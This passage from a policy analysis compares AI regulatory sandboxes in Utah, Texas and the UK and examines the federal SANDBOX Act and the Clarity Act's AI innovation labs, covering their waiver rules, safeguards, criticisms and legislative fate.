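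HB 452 applies to every supplier of such chatbots in Utah, so its defence gives ElizaChat's rivals a way to reduce the legal risk that ElizaChat had needed a private agreement to manage. A general-purpose assistant may fall outside the law if its supplier doesn't present it as a source of therapy and a reasonable person wouldn't take it for one.

The laboratory almost certainly influenced the law. The office lists HB 452 among the laws it supported, and the bill's two sponsors had also sponsored the Act that created the office. But legislators passed the bill only about three months after ElizaChat signed its agreement, and the firm was to introduce its app to schools in phases, so the trial can't have produced much evidence by then. The office more likely learned from interviews, research and negotiating ElizaChat's terms, which fits Allen's argument that regulators can learn a great deal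 without relaxing any rules. The office also used its research to write guidance that any therapist using AI can follow.

### Texas offers longer waivers

Texas goes further than Utah. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets firms test AI systems without a licence or other authorisation that state law normally requires. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs the sandbox in consultation with a new AI council. Any agency that would otherwise regulate the firm must also approve the test.

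An applicant in Texas must describe its system, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would deal with harm. It must also show that it complies with any applicable federal AI laws. A test can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend it for good cause. A test in Utah can also last 36 months, but only if officials renew the agreement twice.

During the test, the attorney general may not bring charges against the firm for breaking a rule that the state has waived, and state agencies may not fine it or suspend its licence for doing so. These protections don't in themselves stop an injured customer from suing. But unlike Utah's health agreements, the Act doesn't require participants to carry insurance, so a small firm might be unable to pay a successful claimant.

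Texas can't waive the Act's list of prohibited practices. Nobody may develop or deploy AI intending to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce sexual images of children. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Many of these protections depend on intent, which limits their reach. If the lending chatbot rejected applicants from one ethnic group because of a flaw in its training data, that effect alone would not prove a breach of the Texas ban. Federal lending law would still apply, as it would in Utah.

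Participants report every quarter on their system's performance, how they are reducing risks and feedback from the people affected. The department must keep trade secrets confidential, but each year it reports to legislators on how many firms have taken part, how the tests have gone and which laws it would change. Whether anyone outside the sandbox learns from it will depend largely on the quality of those annual reports. By July 2026, ABC News was listing Texas among the states waiving rules for AI.

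### The UK's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the British government proposed an economy-wide AI Growth Lab. Ministers or regulators could temporarily modify rules that hold back a promising use of AI, and firms would test it under supervised, time-limited licences. The government suggested starting with fields such as healthcare, transport, professional services and advanced manufacturing. It asked whether central government or individual regulators should run the scheme, and took responses until 2 January 2026. Modifying duties set by Parliament would need new legislation.

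The proposal also included a faster way to make successful changes permanent. This would address regulatory privilege, because a rule relaxed for one firm could soon be relaxed for its competitors. But a short trial with carefully chosen firms could also lead to a permanent change in the law with less parliamentary scrutiny than usual.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, replied that the main obstacles to AI in its field were uncertainty, cost, data and skills rather than the burden of regulation. If so, many firms need advice more than waivers. The government's case is stronger where a rule was written on the assumption that a human would do the work, because advice cannot make an AI system comply with it.

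To answer fears of deregulation, the government ruled out changes to consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. Ministers would have to decide how strictly to apply this list. The rule that only qualified professionals may prescribe exists largely for patients' safety, so a strict reading would probably rule out a pilot like Doctronic's. A loose reading would allow it, but the list would then protect people much less than it appears to.

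The FCA has taken a more cautious approach to AI. Its AI Live Testing scheme, launched in 2025, helps financial firms check AI systems that they are ready to use with real customers. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. FCA staff and a technical partner help firms decide what to measure and how to monitor their systems. The FCA's rules still apply, and the scheme helps firms comply with them.

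## The SANDBOX Act and the dispute over federal waivers

Utah and Texas can relax only their own rules. On 10 September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750). It would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules through the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a White House office that does not currently regulate anyone.

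Cruz presented the bill as the first step in a five-part framework for "light-touch" AI legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* notes that the White House's AI Action Plan had called for an AI sandbox that July. The rest of the framework was still a set of principles, according to Erwin's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*. Cruz had just lost a larger fight over a freeze on state AI laws, which he had championed and the Senate voted 99–1 to drop in July, according to Hendrix and Lennett's *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (2025).

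### One application from start to finish

If the lending chatbot's developer wanted relief from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulations on how lenders explain rejections, it would send OSTP a list of the rules it wanted waived or modified, the foreseeable risks and its plans for reducing them. It would also have to describe the product's benefits, but making its own business more efficient would count, even if borrowers didn't benefit.

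OSTP would have 14 days to pass the application to the bureau. The bureau would then have 90 days to decide, and could request one 30-day extension. It would have to consult companies and technical experts, and weigh the benefits against risks to health and safety, "economic damage" and unfair or deceptive trade practices. If the application also involved another agency's rules, each agency would decide on its own, so the developer might get only part of what it asked for.

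If the bureau missed its deadline, the OSTP director would have to presume that it had no objection and could go ahead. There might then be no list of risks, because that list comes from the bureau's written decision. The developer's agreement with the government must deal with the listed risks, and its warnings to customers draw on the same list.

Refusing a waiver would take more work than approving one. The bureau would have to explain how likely the harm was and why it couldn't approve a narrower version. If the bureau named changes that would satisfy its concerns, the developer would have 60 days to make them and the bureau would have up to 60 more to reconsider. The developer could also appeal to the OSTP director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal answered the bureau's concerns. A director who thought it did could approve the waiver over the bureau's objection.

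The waiver would take effect only after the developer signed an agreement with both the director and the head of the bureau. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the director overrules the bureau head, who then refuses to sign. During the trial, the developer would have to tell customers that the product was being tested and report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

A waiver lasts two years, and the director can renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm is breaking its agreement and can't fix the problem. The bureau has no vote on renewals. The director can revoke a waiver only if the firm breaks the agreement, and must first give the firm at least 30 days to correct the problem. The bill gives the director no express power to end the trial early if the chatbot harms borrowers while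 its developer follows the agreement.

The bill lists the decisions that people can challenge in court, including an agency's written decision, a renewal and a revocation. It doesn't list waivers that the director grants on appeal or after an agency misses its deadline. A court might still review those waivers, but a challenger would first have to persuade it that they are reviewable.

The director can also apply for a waiver without a company's request, if the director thinks it would advance AI. If the agency refuses, the director prepares a reply and then judges whether that reply is good enough. Once the waiver exists, any company can apply to use it, which would reduce regulatory privilege because rivals could get the same relief. It would also go far beyond a test and come close to suspending a rule for a whole industry.

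### What the bill could waive

The bill covers federal agencies' rules, including those Congress ordered them to write, along with their guidance, bulletins and published answers to common questions. It doesn't cover state law or federal statutes, which Congress itself passes. The National Consumer Law Center, which joined a letter against the bill, describes the bill as allowing waivers of "federal law". That is right in the sense that regulations are law, but readers could easily think it includes statutes.

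The legal publication Lawfare gives three examples of requirements that business groups or think tanks want the government to relax for AI. The bill would affect each requirement differently.

| Requirement | Who objects to it | Where it comes from | What a waiver could lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders must explain why they rejected an applicant | US Chamber of Commerce | A statute, with detailed agency rules | The agency's details, but not the basic duty to give specific reasons |
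| Banks should follow 2011 guidance on managing the risks of quantitative models | Business Roundtable | Agency guidance | All of the guidance |
| Transport rules often assume that a human operates the vehicle | Foundation for American Innovation | Largely agency rules, some of which Congress ordered | The rules, including those Congress ordered |

The chatbot's developer would therefore get less from a waiver than it might hope for, while a maker of self-driving cars could get much more. Congress told the transport department to set vehicle safety standards but largely let the department decide what they require. If those standards were waived, the statute would still apply, but the manufacturer would have much less to comply with.

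### Cruz's "not a free pass"

Hendrix and Lennett report that Cruz said at a hearing on the day he introduced the bill that "a regulatory sandbox is not a free pass" and that people using AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else".

The first claim is mostly true. Firms must still obey statutes and any rule that the waiver doesn't name. Customers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or another remedy, such as a court order to stop a harmful practice. The second claim is wrong, because the purpose of a waiver is to free one firm from a rule that binds others. As long as the firm keeps to its agreement, no agency can prosecute it, fine it or suspend its licence for breaking the waived rule.

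The right to sue may also offer less protection than it seems to. The bill protects claims for actual damages but doesn't mention punitive damages or the fixed sums that some laws award without proof of loss. It also doesn't require firms to carry insurance, whereas Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the firm to carry insurance or insure itself.

The SANDBOX Act strangely defines a "risk of economic damage" as a likelihood of "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". That covers a delivery robot that dents a parked car but not a chatbot that steers a family into a loan they can't repay, though the chatbot would do far more financial harm. The bureau could still object if the chatbot's conduct was unfair or deceptive. Discrimination and loss of privacy aren't on the list of risks either, so an agency worried about them would have to present them as unfair practices.

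### The arguments over the bill

Critics worry most about who would hold the power. Goodwin (2025), in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, sees the bill as part of a wider Trump administration move to exempt individual firms, and thinks the practice invites political favours. The bill has more safeguards than he suggests. OSTP would have to take public comment on its criteria for judging risk. Its annual report to Congress would name every firm with a waiver, describe any harm to the public and include the application papers, though firms could withhold trade secrets. But the public could not comment on individual applications, and Congress would read about most waivers only after they had begun. The appeal process is the bill's weakest point, because a presidential appointee could overrule the agency that knows the subject.

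Supporters see the pressure on agencies as an advantage. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, quotes the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, praising the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators". An agency that never answers can block a product as effectively as one that refuses, so a deadline is reasonable. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for some real-world trials, but those normally last a year at most, whereas an agency's silence under the SANDBOX Act could begin a ten-year exemption.

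The two sides also disagree about the bill's breadth. It covers any product, business model or production method that uses AI, even in part. Public Citizen said the bill put public safety on the "chopping block" for the sake of "corporate immunity". The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, thinks it could "completely rewrite federal regulation". The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls it an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. Meta, however, welcomed the "broad scope" because many kinds of business could benefit. "Immunity" is an overstatement, because statutes and private lawsuits survive, but the concern about breadth is sound. A factory that used AI to schedule shifts could ask for relief from a workplace safety rule, and it isn't obvious what anyone would learn about AI from the result.

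Cruz also argues that the United States must beat China in AI. Branch (2025) told a House committee on behalf of Public Citizen that it is a "false premise" to treat regulation and competitiveness as mutually exclusive. Even someone who agrees with Cruz about China could doubt that his argument supports this bill. Lawfare points out that many of his public arguments would apply equally to deregulating AI in general. They don't show why the government should exempt firms one at a time.

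Loesel (2025), in *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test*, makes the better argument that developers still work under rules designed for the "static software of decades past". A rule requiring a steering wheel makes little sense for a driverless car, and a trial is a good way to find out what should replace that rule. But the bill doesn't limit waivers to outdated rules. The applicant must explain why it needs a waiver, but an agency can grant one without finding that the rule is outdated.

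### Would anyone learn from the waivers?

The bill would create a fast track for changing rules. Every year, soon after 1 May, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because firms had operated safely without them. Any member could then propose a joint resolution to make the changes. A committee that didn't act within ten legislative days would lose control of the resolution, and the House would limit debate to two hours. A simple majority could bring the resolution to the Senate floor, but the bill sets no time limit on debate there, so opponents might still be able to block it with a filibuster.

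Americans for Tax Reform said this would help make "a list of every dumb rule standing in the way" and let Congress quickly remove them. If used well, the fast track could spread the benefit of a successful trial to every firm, as the change to Japan's scooter law did.

The procedure leans heavily towards repeal, however. The director can recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", not just because a trial went well. The director must also explain why every rule that an agency waived or refused to waive should be amended or repealed. An agency might refuse a waiver because it would endanger patients, and the director would still have to argue for changing the rule. Congress would learn about harm from the annual report, but the bill provides no similar fast track for strengthening a rule when a trial goes badly.

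Nabil, whose fintech sandbox research came up earlier, supports AI sandboxes but thinks this one would teach regulators little. He works at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which generally favours limited government, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to business. He points out that the bill defines its purpose mainly as growth and jobs, and he considers an annual message to Congress too slow and too political. He wants agencies to apply what they learn directly to their own rules and guidance, with regular public evaluations.

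Nabil would also put each sandbox in the agency that knows the field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. Firms would get relief only from rules that seriously obstructed a test, usually for one or two years. A waiver under the bill can last up to ten years, not the twelve Nabil gives, which is the life of the programme. This error hardly weakens his objection to the length of the waivers. Congress could meet much of that objection by removing the near-automatic renewals, since the first two-year term already fits within his limit.

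Nabil also warns that a sandbox without support from both parties may not last. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped its compliance sandbox in 2022 under President Biden, then announced in 2025 under President Trump that the sandbox would return. A company that built its product around a waiver could lose the waiver after an election.

### What it would mean for frontier models

Much of the dispute concerns AI in lending, medicine or transport, where agencies already have many rules. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so a company releasing one would have fewer federal rules to seek waivers from. For the risks that worry AI safety researchers most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, the bill would for now change less than its critics' broader language suggests.

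This could change quickly. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a Trump administration framework that is a de facto licensing system for AI models. The government had not published it by mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered. If an agency turned the framework into a rule or formal guidance, the SANDBOX Act would let the OSTP director consider waiving it. The director could also consider waiving any safety rule that an agency later wrote for frontier models, unless Congress excluded it.

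### The AI Innovation Labs in the crypto bill

A second federal proposal has advanced further than Cruz's. Section 10509 of the Senate's *Clarity Act*, a cryptocurrency regulation bill of more than 600 pages, would create "AI innovation labs" at the financial regulators. A similar House bill, H.R. 4801, passed the Financial Services Committee in June 2026.

Banks and other regulated firms could start applying a year after the law took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). They would have to show that they had safeguards to protect consumers and financial stability and to prevent money laundering. Each firm would propose an "alternative compliance strategy" to replace the rules it wanted to avoid. The regulator would have to approve any project that was "more likely than not" to meet the requirements.

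Woodall (2026), in *Sandbox or Quicksand*, gives the most detailed criticism. In his reading, the labs could suspend enforcement of regulations and, unlike the SANDBOX Act, of statutes too. A bank using the lending chatbot could then ask for relief from the statutory duty to give specific reasons. Projects would last at least a year, with no maximum. Regulators would keep their powers over fraud, market manipulation and unsafe practices, but could otherwise enforce only the substitute terms. They would need a court order to stop a project that put consumers in "immediate danger".

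Woodall calls this a rubber stamp. "More likely than not" is the ordinary standard of proof in a civil lawsuit, so it isn't inherently lax, but it becomes lax if firms can meet the requirements just by describing their plans, as he believes they can. He is less convincing when he argues that regulators couldn't impose meaningful limits, because the text lets them restrict a project's size and add "any other limitations or conditions". A strict regulator could use that phrase to impose substantial limits, though a lenient one wouldn't have to. The labs have one advantage over Cruz's bill because the agencies that supervise the firms would make the decisions, much as Nabil recommends.

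Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders on 31 July to oppose the labs. They said AI can lower costs and widen access to financial services, but that firms already use it for customer service, lending and trading while obeying the law. This is a good challenge to the idea of the labs. Neither chamber's bill requires an applicant to show how each rule prevents it from using AI, according to Woodall, so a firm could seek relief from rules it already follows.

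### Three bills and a deadline

The Clarity Act failed its first vote on the Senate floor on 15 September 2026. It got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026) reports that the main dispute was over ethics rules and whether they would stop President Trump and his family from profiting from crypto. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) adds that opponents also thought the bill too lenient on the industry. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what senators think of AI sandboxes.

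Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's main author, declared it finished that day. By mid-November she was defending it again, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, asked whether it could still pass in time. The SANDBOX Act has seen less activity. As of May 2026, the latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2750* was the bill's referral to Cruz's own committee on the day he introduced it. Senator Mike Lee of Utah has proposed a broader version, the PIONEER Act, which would open federal waivers to firms in any industry.

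Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Cruz and Lee could reintroduce theirs, and other senators could revive the labs, separately or in a new crypto bill. But Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship and Democratic chairs will decide whether these proposals get hearings.
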